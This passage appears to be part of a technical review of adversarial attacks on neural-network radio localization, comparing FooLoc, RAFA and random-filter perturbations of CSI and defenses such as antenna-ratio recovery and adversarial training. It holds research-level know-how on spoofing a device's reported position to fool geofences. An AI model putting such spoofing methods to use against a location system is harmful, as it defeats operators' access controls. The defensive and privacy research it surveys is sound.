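Here $c$ is one set of conditions, such as a particular packet sent from a particular position, and $T$ is the range of conditions and how often each occurs. $X_c$ is the table of amplitudes the receiver would measure without the attack, and $\gamma \odot X_c$ is the same table with each subcarrier scaled by its factor. A value of $R$ means little without $T$. A set of factors might succeed for 95% of the packets from a laptop on a desk and for 40% once someone pushes the laptop 10 cm to the left, and both would be correct values of $R$. FooLoc's success rate estimates $R$ for packets from a device that stays in one spot.

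### What changes before the attack

Five things can differ between when the attacker computes a perturbation and when the network processes it: the noise in each packet, the device's position, the signal timing, the channel (which the attacker may have measured from the wrong end), and the network itself, if the attacker had to guess it. An attacker can average over a source of variation or measure it again. RAFA averages over random phases and delays but keeps re-estimating the channel from the attacker to the base station, because Liu and colleagues consider that channel's effect essentially unbounded.

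| What changes | FooLoc | Short filter, white-box | RAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in each packet | Averages over measurements from one spot | Assumes the attacker knows the exact measurement | Averages over simulated noise |
| Channel | Measures it in the opposite direction | Assumes the attacker knows it | Measures the attacker's own channel in the opposite direction and averages over the user's |
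| Timing | No effect, because the change is part of the packet | No effect, for the same reason | Averages over random phases and delays |
| Attacker's position | New factors for each spot | New filter for each measurement | New perturbation when the attacker's channel changes |
| Network | Trains a substitute | Assumes the attacker knows it | Trains a substitute |

Huang and colleagues' white-box filter does not have to be robust, because they compute it for the exact table it will alter. Their white-box results show what an attacker with perfect information can do, within the limits of their search.

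### One set of factors for one spot

Two packets from the same spot never give exactly the same CSI, so factors fitted to one measurement might have little effect on the next. In FooLoc, Xiao and colleagues therefore average the objective's penalty, the distance by which an estimate misses the target disc, over many measurements from that spot.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.75 m and there are two measurements. One set of factors puts the estimates 0.1 m and 1.5 m from the target, and another puts them 0.6 m and 0.7 m away. On the first measurement alone, both sets have a penalty of zero, so the search does not favor either. The average penalty over both measurements is 0.375 for the first set and still zero for the second.

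The perturbation that Xiao and colleagues call universal covers only packets from one spot. In the meeting room, the 119 pairs of true and target spots for the fully connected network needed 119 separate sets of factors. An intruder who walks to another spot has to start again. FooLoc used 250 measurements at each spot. Access points typically send about ten beacons (short announcements of the network) per second, so collecting that many measurements from beacons alone would take about 25 seconds. Replies to the intruder's own packets would speed this up.

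The average also covers only what varied while the attacker was recording. The corridor recordings include some of the disturbance from people using the stairs at one end, but not the effect of someone moving a desk the next day or of a device shifting slightly.

A perturbation can fail when the device moves slightly. Suppose a laptop stands between the access point and a wall that reflects the signal back to it. Moving the laptop 1.5 cm towards the wall lengthens the direct path by 1.5 cm and shortens the reflected path equally. The difference between the two path lengths changes by 3 cm, which at 5 GHz can turn reinforcement into cancellation on some subcarriers. The network may still locate the laptop correctly, since it has learned from many such patterns, but the attacker fitted the factors to the old pattern.

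The definition could include movement in the same way as noise. The attacker would slide the laptop within a radius $r$ of its spot while recording, and average over those positions. For an untargeted attack, the true position in the objective would have to move with the laptop. Xiao and colleagues did not try this, and it would probably require changes larger than their 15% limit or reduce the success rate.

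### Measuring the channel from the wrong end

The network in the access point takes the uplink as its input. The uplink is the channel from the device to the access point, and only the access point can measure it. The device can measure the downlink, the channel in the other direction, from any packet the access point sends. FooLoc computes its factors on downlink measurements and applies them to uplink transmissions.

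The two channels are similar because a path's attenuation and delay don't depend on which end transmits. This property is called reciprocity, and RAFA also relies on it. To check this, Xiao and colleagues left one router in place and moved another between three spots. The amplitude curves for the two directions had similar shapes at each spot, and spots closer together had more similar curves.

The radios at the two ends still differ in their receiver noise, their gain settings and the phase shifts their circuits add. FooLoc avoids much of this difficulty because its target networks discard phase and rescale the amplitudes before using them. The targeted success rate of about 73% on stored data already includes any loss from the substitution, since Xiao and colleagues tested the factors on uplink measurements. Testing the same factors on fresh downlink measurements would show how large that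 loss is.

The substitution depends on both directions using the same frequencies, as they do in Wi-Fi. Many cellular systems use separate frequencies, an arrangement that Liu and colleagues describe as dominant in the United States. If a reflected path is 15 m longer than the direct one, a 10 MHz gap between the two directions is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation. Signals still travel the same paths in both directions, so a neural network can learn to predict one channel from the other, as FIRE does. A phone would need such a predictor to use FooLoc's method on these systems.

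### The precedent in physical image attacks

Image researchers faced the same problem when they moved from stored pictures to printed ones. An altered photograph often stopped fooling the classifier once somebody printed it and photographed it from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method they called expectation over transformation. They choose a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotation, rescaling, camera noise and changes of lighting, and look for an image $x'$ that works on average over all of them:

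$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y_t$ is the target label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, which keeps the altered image close to the original. The method measures the distance $d$ between the two images after the transformation, because the classifier receives only the transformed image. Xiao and colleagues likewise compute their perturbation-to-signal ratio from the CSI at the access point.

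The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many angles, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, gave it another wrong label 16 times, and labeled it a turtle twice. The attack was less successful with a printed baseball whose target label was "espresso". The classifier labeled it espresso 59 times, gave it another wrong label 31 times, and labeled it correctly 10 times.

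RAFA follows this method closely, with random phases and delays in place of camera angles. FooLoc is closer to an older approach, which Athalye and colleagues contrast with their own. In that approach, an attacker collects a fixed set of photographs and finds one change that works on all of them. Recorded measurements contain the real noise and hardware errors, which a simulation might get wrong, but only a simulation can include conditions that have not occurred yet, if the attacker thinks of them.

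Athalye and colleagues note that their method guarantees nothing outside the chosen distribution, and that a wider distribution generally needs a larger perturbation. They also distinguish their goal from that of a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many images. In preliminary experiments, universal perturbations did not survive transformations any better by default. The ordinary universal perturbation that Liu and colleagues transmitted against FIRE had the same weakness.

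### Tests over time and in changed surroundings

Recent work has tested perturbations more thoroughly against the passage of time than against movement. Ma and colleagues attacked networks that identify a transmitter from small flaws in its hardware. They used packets from late summer 2022 to compute a universal perturbation that made a convolutional network misidentify about 84% of packets. The perturbation worked about as well on packets from late December and early January, so an attacker would rarely need to recompute it.

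That result is weak evidence about localization. The devices stood still, two meters from the receiver with a clear line of sight, and the processing in front of the network was designed to remove the effect of the channel, which a localization network depends on. Ma and colleagues also added the perturbation to the processed data instead of sending it over a channel.

Their tests against an unknown network are more relevant. A perturbation computed on one network and tried on another succeeded between 49% and 90% of the time, and transfer was worst between convolutional and recurrent designs. Success topped out at 90% because a strong universal perturbation made the network attribute every packet to the same one of ten devices, so packets that really came from that device still counted as correct. A similar perturbation against a localization network might send every estimate to one place,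 which would look like an untargeted success for every device except those already there.

Other studies test changed surroundings only indirectly. WiIntruder's effect on its localization network differed by only 0.1% between a meeting room and an office, but Cao and colleagues collected data and trained the network separately in each. The 2025 benchmark by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes perturbs stored arrays without considering the room's geometry, so it can't show what happens when a device or furniture moves. A direct test would be to compute the factors at one spot, move the device by a few centimeters and then by a meter, and record the success rate at each distance without recomputing the factors.

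### Unknown networks and random scaling

Xiao and colleagues tested an untargeted attack by an attacker who does not know the network. They trained one of their two networks as the victim and the other as the attacker's substitute, then swapped them. The substitute learned from downlink measurements that the attacker had collected at 40 known spots in the same room, so the attacker had surveyed the room about as thoroughly as the operator.

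The control was random factors with limits of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, averaged over ten runs each. FooLoc stayed within 0.15 and was weaker without knowledge of the network, but it still beat the strongest random attack, at 0.45, on the fully connected network and roughly matched it on the convolutional one. Random scaling therefore needed about three times the range to do comparable damage, which is good evidence that the optimization found something specific to these networks.

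Xiao and colleagues drew each random factor independently, so the factors jump from one subcarrier to the next, while FooLoc's objective favors smooth changes, which weakens the comparison. If the networks respond mainly to the broad shape of the amplitude curve, they may partly ignore rapid jumps, and smooth random factors could do more harm at the same size. A better control would match the smoothness of FooLoc's perturbation as well as its size.

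### Four attackers with different knowledge

The random filters of Huang and colleagues are smooth, because a filter with only a few taps can't change abruptly between neighboring subcarriers. They compared four attackers:

- The white-box attacker has full information, including the measured CSI, and searches for the filter that moves the estimate farthest.
- The transfer attacker also has the CSI but uses a different network. Indoors it was one trained for a second access point on the opposite side of the laboratory, and outdoors it was one trained on simulated channels.
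- The pool attacker has no CSI. It computes filters in advance for random locations in the area and picks one at random.
- The random attacker draws the amplitude and phase of each tap at random and scales the filter to unit norm. It knows nothing about the network or the channel.

Outdoors, random filters with eight taps raised the mean error from 23 m to 68 m and the median from 4 m to 24 m. The white-box attack did the most damage. The transfer and pool attacks were only marginally more effective than the random filters.

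Indoors, the four attackers finished close together:

| Attacker | Mean error indoors |
|---|---|
| None | about 8 cm |
| Random | about 63 cm |
| Pool or transfer | about 65 to 66 cm |
| White-box | about 68 to 69 cm |

An attacker with complete knowledge of the network and the channel increased the error by only 5 to 6 cm more than an attacker with no knowledge. The random filter accounts for about nine-tenths of the total increase in error. It also passes every robustness test in this section, because it does not depend on the channel, the network or the device's position and so does not go out of date when they change.

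The small gap may partly reflect a weak search. Huang and colleagues note that their gradient method is not guaranteed to find the best filter and that other algorithms may do better. One could check this by drawing a thousand random filters for each measurement and keeping the one that moves the estimate farthest. A white-box attacker has all the information needed to do this, so if the random search beat the gradient method, the advantage of white-box knowledge would be larger than 5 to 6 cm.

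Random changes were much less effective in the simulated attack on DLoc, where Gaussian noise with RAFA's budget added only 2 cm to the median error, compared with 71 cm for RAFA. The type of randomness probably explains much of the difference. Gaussian noise varies from one subcarrier to the next, and DLoc combines all the subcarriers, so much of the noise averages out. A random filter acts like a few extra echoes, which survive this processing and resemble the features that a localization network uses.

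### Is it still an adversarial example?

If random changes do almost as well as optimized ones, there is a good case for not calling the result an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues made the surprising finding that classifiers tolerated heavy random noise but failed under tiny, carefully chosen changes. Huang and colleagues' eight-tap filters change the amplitudes by nearly half, even when the filters are random, and a network that has never seen such CSI may fail because the input is unfamiliar. On this view, the experiment measures how well the network tolerates distortion, and only the extra 5 to 6 cm from optimizing the filters measures its weakness to an adversary.

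The case for using the term rests on the formal definition. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted condition requires a wrong answer and a bounded change, however the attacker found the change. A phone user who sends a random filter intends to make the network wrong and succeeds. An attack that needs no knowledge of the network should also worry the operator more than one that needs its parameters, because anyone can carry it out.

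The random filter should count as a successful attack if the question is whether users can hide their position. To find out whether the network has the weakness found in image classifiers, we should compare optimized changes with random ones of the same size and smoothness. By that comparison, the evidence of such a weakness is strong for DLoc, fairly strong for FooLoc's networks, and weak for Huang and colleagues' indoor system.

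Targeted attacks hardly need to be compared with random perturbations, because a random perturbation isn't directed at a chosen location. FooLoc's 73% success rate in the meeting room is far above what perturbations in random directions would achieve, so the attack depends on information about the network, the channel or both, and it can fail when that information is out of date.

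## Whether the attack works on a receiver that expects it

FooLoc's definitions of success take the localization network as finished. Xiao and colleagues train it once on unaltered signals and then search for factors that fool it, and the access point never responds. An operator who knows about such attacks can change how the receiver processes CSI, or retrain the network, and the attacker then faces a different function. Alla and Loscri write the operator's problem as

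$$\min_{f}\ \max_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}}\ \|f(\Delta(H)) - \mathbf{L}\|$$

Here $H$ is what the receivers measure from a device at $\mathbf{L}$, $\Delta$ is the attacker's change, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, and $f$ is the function that estimates the position. An attack on a trained network solves the inner maximization for a fixed $f$, whereas the operator chooses $f$ knowing that an attacker will solve it. A small $\mathcal{D}$ helps the operator, and $\mathcal{D}$ is very small for a device with one antenna.

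### What a shared factor leaves unchanged

In the earlier example with two receive antennas and three subcarriers, the device scaled its signal by 1.10, 0.95 and 0.90. Both antennas share each factor, so the ratio between them stays the same:

| Antenna 1 divided by antenna 2 | Subcarrier 1 | Subcarrier 2 | Subcarrier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the attack | 1.0/0.6 = 1.67 | 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 | 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 |
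| With the attack | 1.10/0.66 = 1.67 | 0.76/0.855 = 0.89 | 0.45/0.63 = 0.71 |

Any nonzero factor, real or complex, cancels in the same way. Noise aside, a network that receives only these ratios outputs the same position with and without the attack.

Wi-Fi sensing researchers already use such ratios for other reasons. *FarSense* (2019) tracks breathing with the ratio of two antennas' CSI, because the division cancels most of the amplitude noise and the random phase offset. *Path to Diversity* (2026), a primer on sensing with ordinary Wi-Fi equipment, lists the ratio among the standard corrections for hardware errors and notes that it leaves only relative measurements. A device that scales its pilots appears in the receiver's equations as the same kind of hardware error.

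In FooLoc's meeting room, taking ratios would reduce each packet from 112 amplitudes to 56 numbers, so the receiver would lose as many numbers as the device could set. Some of the lost information would help to locate an honest device, such as the overall signal strength, which falls with distance. Ratios also become erratic when the antenna in the denominator receives almost nothing. A receiver can avoid this by dividing each amplitude by the square root of the sum of the squared amplitudes over all antennas on that subcarrier. On subcarrier 1 this gives 0.86 and 0.51, again with or without the attack.

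The networks that FooLoc attacks rescale the amplitudes to between 0 and 1 "along the antenna dimension" before the first layer. If that step had rescaled the two antennas' amplitudes relative to each other on each subcarrier, the device's factor would have canceled and the networks would have had this protection. The attack worked, so the networks presumably rescaled each antenna's values across the band instead.

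### Dividing out the common pattern

Stephan and colleagues built a recovery method on the same fact for receivers with many antennas. Let $\mathbf{o}_n$ be the list of values that antenna $n$ measures on all the subcarriers, $\mathbf{h}_n$ the true channel and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ the device's factors, so that $\mathbf{o}_n = \boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \mathbf{h}_n$. The receiver then takes three steps:

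1. It averages $\mathbf{o}_n \mathbf{o}_n^H$ over the antennas. The result is a square matrix $\mathbf{R}$ that records how each pair of subcarriers varies together.
2. It computes the principal eigenvector of $\mathbf{R}$, which is the unit-length pattern across subcarriers that best matches the readings of all the antennas together:
$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{w}\|=1} \sum_n |\mathbf{w}^H \mathbf{o}_n|^2$$
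3. It divides each antenna's readings by this pattern, subcarrier by subcarrier.

If the true channels have the common pattern $\boldsymbol{\vartheta}$, the altered ones have the common pattern $\boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \boldsymbol{\vartheta}$, and the division cancels $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$. It also removes $\boldsymbol{\vartheta}$, which includes effects such as those of the receiver's filters. Stephan and colleagues claim to recover features that depend on the device's position and not on its signal, but they do not claim to recover the channel.

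Applied to the two-antenna example, the method gives the following values for antenna 1:

| Antenna 1 | Subcarrier 1 | Subcarrier 2 | Subcarrier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, no attack | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Measured, attack | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| After recovery, no attack | 1.63 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| After recovery, attack | 1.62 | 1.24 | 1.11 |

The attack changes the measured values by 5% to 10% and the recovered ones by less than 1%. A small difference remains because the derivation ignores the condition that the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{R}$ must be orthogonal. Scaling the subcarriers unequally breaks this orthogonality, so $\boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \boldsymbol{\vartheta}$ is only approximately the new principal eigenvector. It is exact if the device changes only the phases, and a good approximation if one pattern dominates the channels, which Stephan and colleagues expect whenever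 the echoes die out quickly.

They tested the method on channel recordings from an industrial site with four separate arrays of eight antennas, using 20,851 measurements for training and the same number for testing. They altered each test measurement with a new random 16-tap filter of the kind Huang and colleagues had proposed. The table gives the mean position error. The "ordinary" network was trained on the original CSI, and the "recovery" network was trained on CSI that had gone through the three steps.

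| Receiver | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Recovery, no attack | Recovery, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four arrays of eight antennas | 0.12 m | 3.21 m | 0.10 m | 0.11 m |
| Four arrays of four | 0.16 m | 3.75 m | 0.15 m | 0.16 m |
| Four single antennas | 0.34 m | 7.01 m | 0.56 m | 0.57 m |
| Two arrays of eight | 0.21 m | 6.39 m | 0.28 m | 0.28 m |
| One array of eight | 0.27 m | 4.56 m | 0.57 m | 0.61 m |

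With all 32 antennas, recovery removes the effect of the attack without reducing accuracy. With fewer, it still removes the effect, but the receiver becomes less accurate for everybody. The error without an attack grows by about two-thirds with four single antennas and doubles with one array of eight. Four antennas spread around the site did slightly better under attack than eight in one place, so the distance between antennas matters as well as their number. Nearby antennas receive similar channels, so the method discards much of the information that identifies the position. The access point in FooLoc's experiments had two antennas in one box, fewer than any receiver in this table.

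Huang and colleagues had speculated that systems with receivers in several places would be harder to attack, because all the receivers measure the same perturbation. In these tests, the four arrays alone gave little protection, since the ordinary network's error grew 27-fold. The arrays helped once the receiver used what the antennas had in common.

Stephan and colleagues also tested two methods that don't need a survey of labeled positions. Channel charting learns a map by placing similar measurements close together. After they aligned the map with the true positions, its mean error was 0.47 m without the attack, 2.96 m with it, and 0.74 m with both the attack and recovery. The error of triangulation from angles of arrival, a much older method, rose only from 1.18 m to 1.48 m under attack. A receiver computes these angles from differences between antennas, which don't change when all antennas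 share the same factor. Under attack, triangulation was more than twice as accurate as the unprotected neural network.

### An attacker who knows about the recovery

All these tests used random filters, but optimized ones, such as FooLoc's factors and the white-box filters of Huang and colleagues, would also fail against a receiver that works with plain ratios. If the network's output depends only on ratios, changing $\gamma_k$ cannot change the loss. The gradient that FooLoc's search follows, $\sum_n x_{n,k}\, g_{n,k}$ (amplitude times loss gradient, summed over antennas), is then zero on every subcarrier, so the search has no direction to follow.

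The eigenvector method leaves a small remainder, and an attacker who knows the method could search for the factors that make it largest. Under FooLoc's limit of 15%, the search could increase the remainder only slightly. A filter that concentrates power on a few subcarriers might increase it more, since those subcarriers would then dominate the pattern in step 2. Stephan and colleagues did not test such an attacker. An operator concerned about one can use plain ratios, which leave no remainder.

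The attacker can still use noise to make the ratio between two antennas unreliable. Suppose each antenna receives a subcarrier at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, so the ratio fluctuates by about 4.5%. If the device cuts its amplitude on that subcarrier to a tenth, the fluctuation grows to about 45%. The device cannot choose what the receiver measures there, however, and it loses data capacity on every subcarrier it weakens. This could help a user make their position less precise, but would be of little use to an intruder who needs the receiver to report a particular position. At FooLoc's lower limit of 0.85 times the original amplitude, the fluctuation would rise only from 4.5% to 5.3%.

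The algebra doesn't cover a second transmitter. Its signal reaches each antenna through its own channel $g_{n,k}$, and with $v_k$ for the attacker's signal divided by the pilot, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{h_{1,k} + g_{1,k}v_k}{h_{2,k} + g_{2,k}v_k}$$

This equals $h_{1,k}/h_{2,k}$ only if the two channels have the same ratio between antennas. In the earlier example of an interfering transmitter, the ratio fell from 1.67 to 1.5. RAFA, WiIntruder, relays and reflecting surfaces also change the ratios in this way. Loki moves an object in the room, which changes the true channel, so recovery would preserve the effect. By contrast, the malicious router firmware that Li and colleagues studied scales the legitimate transmitter's pilots, so taking the ratio cancels the scaling if the router sends from one antenna.

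A device with several antennas also escapes, as Stephan and colleagues acknowledge, because every receive antenna then measures a different mixture. Recent work on location privacy uses this freedom to falsify the direction of arrival. *On Beamforming for Transmitter Location Privacy in MIMO Systems* (2025) proposes a way to do so without suppressing the direct path, and *Location Privacy for ISAC Systems* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to systems that communicate and sense with one signal. The measure compares the power that seems to come from a fake direction $\hat{\phi}$ with the power from the true direction $\phi$:

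$$\frac{\mathbf{a}(\hat{\phi})^H\, \mathbf{S}\, \mathbf{a}(\hat{\phi})}{\mathbf{a}(\phi)^H\, \mathbf{S}\, \mathbf{a}(\phi)}$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}(\phi)$ is the pattern that a wave from direction $\phi$ produces across the receiver's antennas, and $\mathbf{S}$ is the covariance matrix of the received signals. A value above 1 means that the fake direction looks stronger than the true one. Suppose a reflection off a wall normally arrives with 0.3 times the amplitude of the direct path. If the device sends four times as much amplitude towards the wall as along the direct path, the reflection arrives with 1.2 times the direct path's amplitude, and the ratio of powers is about 1.4. With no reflected path, the wave always arrives from the true direction, so the value can't exceed 1, however many antennas the device has.

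### Training on altered signals

An operator can also leave the input as it is and teach the network to cope. Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. In AdvLoc, Wang and colleagues minimize

$$\tilde{L} = c\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-c)\,L(\theta, x + \eta, y)$$

where $\eta$ is a perturbation computed against the current network and $c = 0.5$ gives clean and altered inputs equal weight. They trained separate networks against the fast gradient sign method, the momentum iterative method and projected gradient descent. Without an attack, accuracy at the surveyed spots stayed very close to that of the original network.

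Adversarial training worked best against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. In the laboratory at $\epsilon = 1$, it raised accuracy under attack from about 0.36 to 0.80. At positions outside the training data, the attack then added about 0.04 m to the error of 2.28 m, compared with 0.33 m before adversarial training. Against the two iterative attacks, accuracy at the surveyed spots improved by more than 0.25 on average, but in the laboratory the error at new positions did not improve. In the corridor, where reflections are weak, adversarial training helped against all three attacks.

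The 0.80 accuracy at the largest budget probably overstates the trained network's robustness. Accuracy stayed above 0.74 across all budgets, so it seems to have been lower at some smaller budget. If so, the one-step attack missed successful perturbations at the largest budget, as the unconstrained search of Gopalakrishnan and Hailes did. Wang and colleagues warn that a network trained against one kind of attack remains vulnerable to others.

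Huang and colleagues trained their networks on randomly filtered CSI, so the operator doesn't have to assume anything about how the attacker chooses a filter. Indoors, random filters cause about nine-tenths of the attack's damage anyway. The trained networks withstood the white-box attack better as filters grew longer, both indoors and outdoors, but were less accurate when there was no attack. Huang and colleagues graph this loss of accuracy but don't state its size.

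Training a network on the same position under many random filters has a drawback similar to that of recovery with few antennas. The network has to learn to ignore patterns that all the antennas share, and some of those patterns help to locate honest users. Recovery removes the shared pattern by calculation, so the network doesn't have to learn to ignore it.

The choice of CSI feature also affects how well the attack works. Huang and colleagues compared the autocorrelation of the CSI with a simpler feature, the sizes of the channel's taps. Outdoors, the autocorrelation was more robust but slightly less accurate without an attack. Indoors, it was more accurate without an attack, but the simpler feature was more robust after training. Because the ranking changed between sites, an operator can't rely on one from another site.

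The most demanding test of these defenses is the benchmark by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, which covers activity recognition and identification. They trained at a budget of 20 dB and attacked at 10 dB with 200 steps and ten restarts. Activity recognition accuracy fell from 95.2% to 36.3% on one dataset and from 84.4% to 9.0% on the other. Identification accuracy stayed above 98%, but in that test the attacker had to produce one particular wrong identity.

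They also tried randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input and can prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer. This gave a certified accuracy of 82.1% for activities on the first collection, where the attack cut accuracy to 28.6%. The certified figure is higher because it concerns much smaller changes than the attack makes. The certificate covers changes with a norm of up to about 0.59 on average. An input has 85,500 values, so if a typical value is about 1, the 10 dB attack has a norm of about 92, more than 150 times as large. FooLoc's changes would also be far too large for such a certificate to cover.

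### Comparing several receivers

Alla and Loscri's system, Sec5GLoc, relies on receivers in different places, called anchors. Their data came from a warehouse of about 1,200 m² with eight anchors. The same small network summarizes the signal each anchor receives, and an attention mechanism compares these summaries to set each anchor's weight. The system also uses the anchors' coordinates and the differences in arrival time between them, so the estimate has to fit the geometry.

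The simulated attack added a false early echo to the stored signal of the anchor with the largest weight. The echo had half the strength of the main peak and was timed as if the device were 5 m closer. As mentioned earlier, this attack raised the mean error to 0.81 m. In some cases the anchor's weight fell from about 0.3 to 0.1. Without the attention mechanism, the attack added about 1.38 m of error.

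Removing that anchor raised the error to 0.93 m, more than the false echo did. Jamming the anchor would therefore have done more damage than the simulated spoofing, which was far from a worst case. Alla and Loscri did not train the network on attacks, and they caution that defending against an adversary who fools several anchors in a geometrically consistent way would probably require explicit adversarial training or better anomaly detection.

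When a single-antenna device filters its own transmission, the weights can't isolate a bad anchor, but the time differences still help. Any delay the filter adds is the same at every anchor, so it cancels in the differences.

### When the attacker is the user

Xiao et al. treat the attacker as an intruder, whereas Huang et al. and Stephan et al. treat the attacker as a user avoiding tracking and the adversary as whoever runs the receiver. The adversary doesn't have to be the network operator, since anyone in range with suitable equipment can measure CSI. Huang et al. point out that a record of locations can reveal where people live and work, which clinics they visit and when they are away from home.

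An error of 0.11 m after recovery helps the operator of a geofence but weakens the phone user's privacy. Stephan and colleagues present their result as evidence that location privacy needs better protection.

The limits of recovery also affect geofence operators and phone users differently. A geofence operator has to protect access points that are already installed and may have only two antennas. A phone user has to hide from every receiver in range without knowing how many antennas each one has. The user also can't change a signal after sending it, while an eavesdropper who stored the measurements can apply recovery to them later.

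Whether the attack works depends largely on whether the user is hiding from the intended receiver or from a third party. A user hiding from a third party can share a secret with the intended receiver. In *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace*, the phase changes come from a random generator whose key the receiver also holds, so the receiver can reproduce and undo them. A third party with several antennas can still get the ratios between the antennas' signals without the key, because the phase changes cancel. Eigenvector recovery is exact when the user changes only the phase.

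Huang and colleagues suggest encrypting the pilots so that only the intended receiver could estimate the channel. But they note that blind channel estimation, which works without known pilots, could still succeed if the packet and the period in which the channel stays constant are long enough. Encryption also doesn't hide the ratio between two antennas' channels. If antenna $n$ receives $h_{n,k}s_k$, dividing one antenna's signal by another's removes $s_k$ whether or not the eavesdropper knows it. Stephan and colleagues therefore define their method for any unknown signal that has no zeros at the observed frequencies.

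Users could instead hide their location by transmitting from several antennas, but the protection depends on the receiver. *Privacy-Preserving Localization via Transmit Antenna Selection and Permutation* assumes an eavesdropper with one antenna and no reflected paths, so it does not address the receivers that defeated single-antenna users. Li and Mitra also start with a one-antenna eavesdropper, but they analyze one with several antennas separately. Huang and colleagues expect that directing the signal with several antennas would fool more systems but somewhat reduce link quality, and that a receiver that also had cameras or radar would probably defeat it. They think laws against such tracking are not enough on their own, because the tracking is passive and a phone can't detect it.
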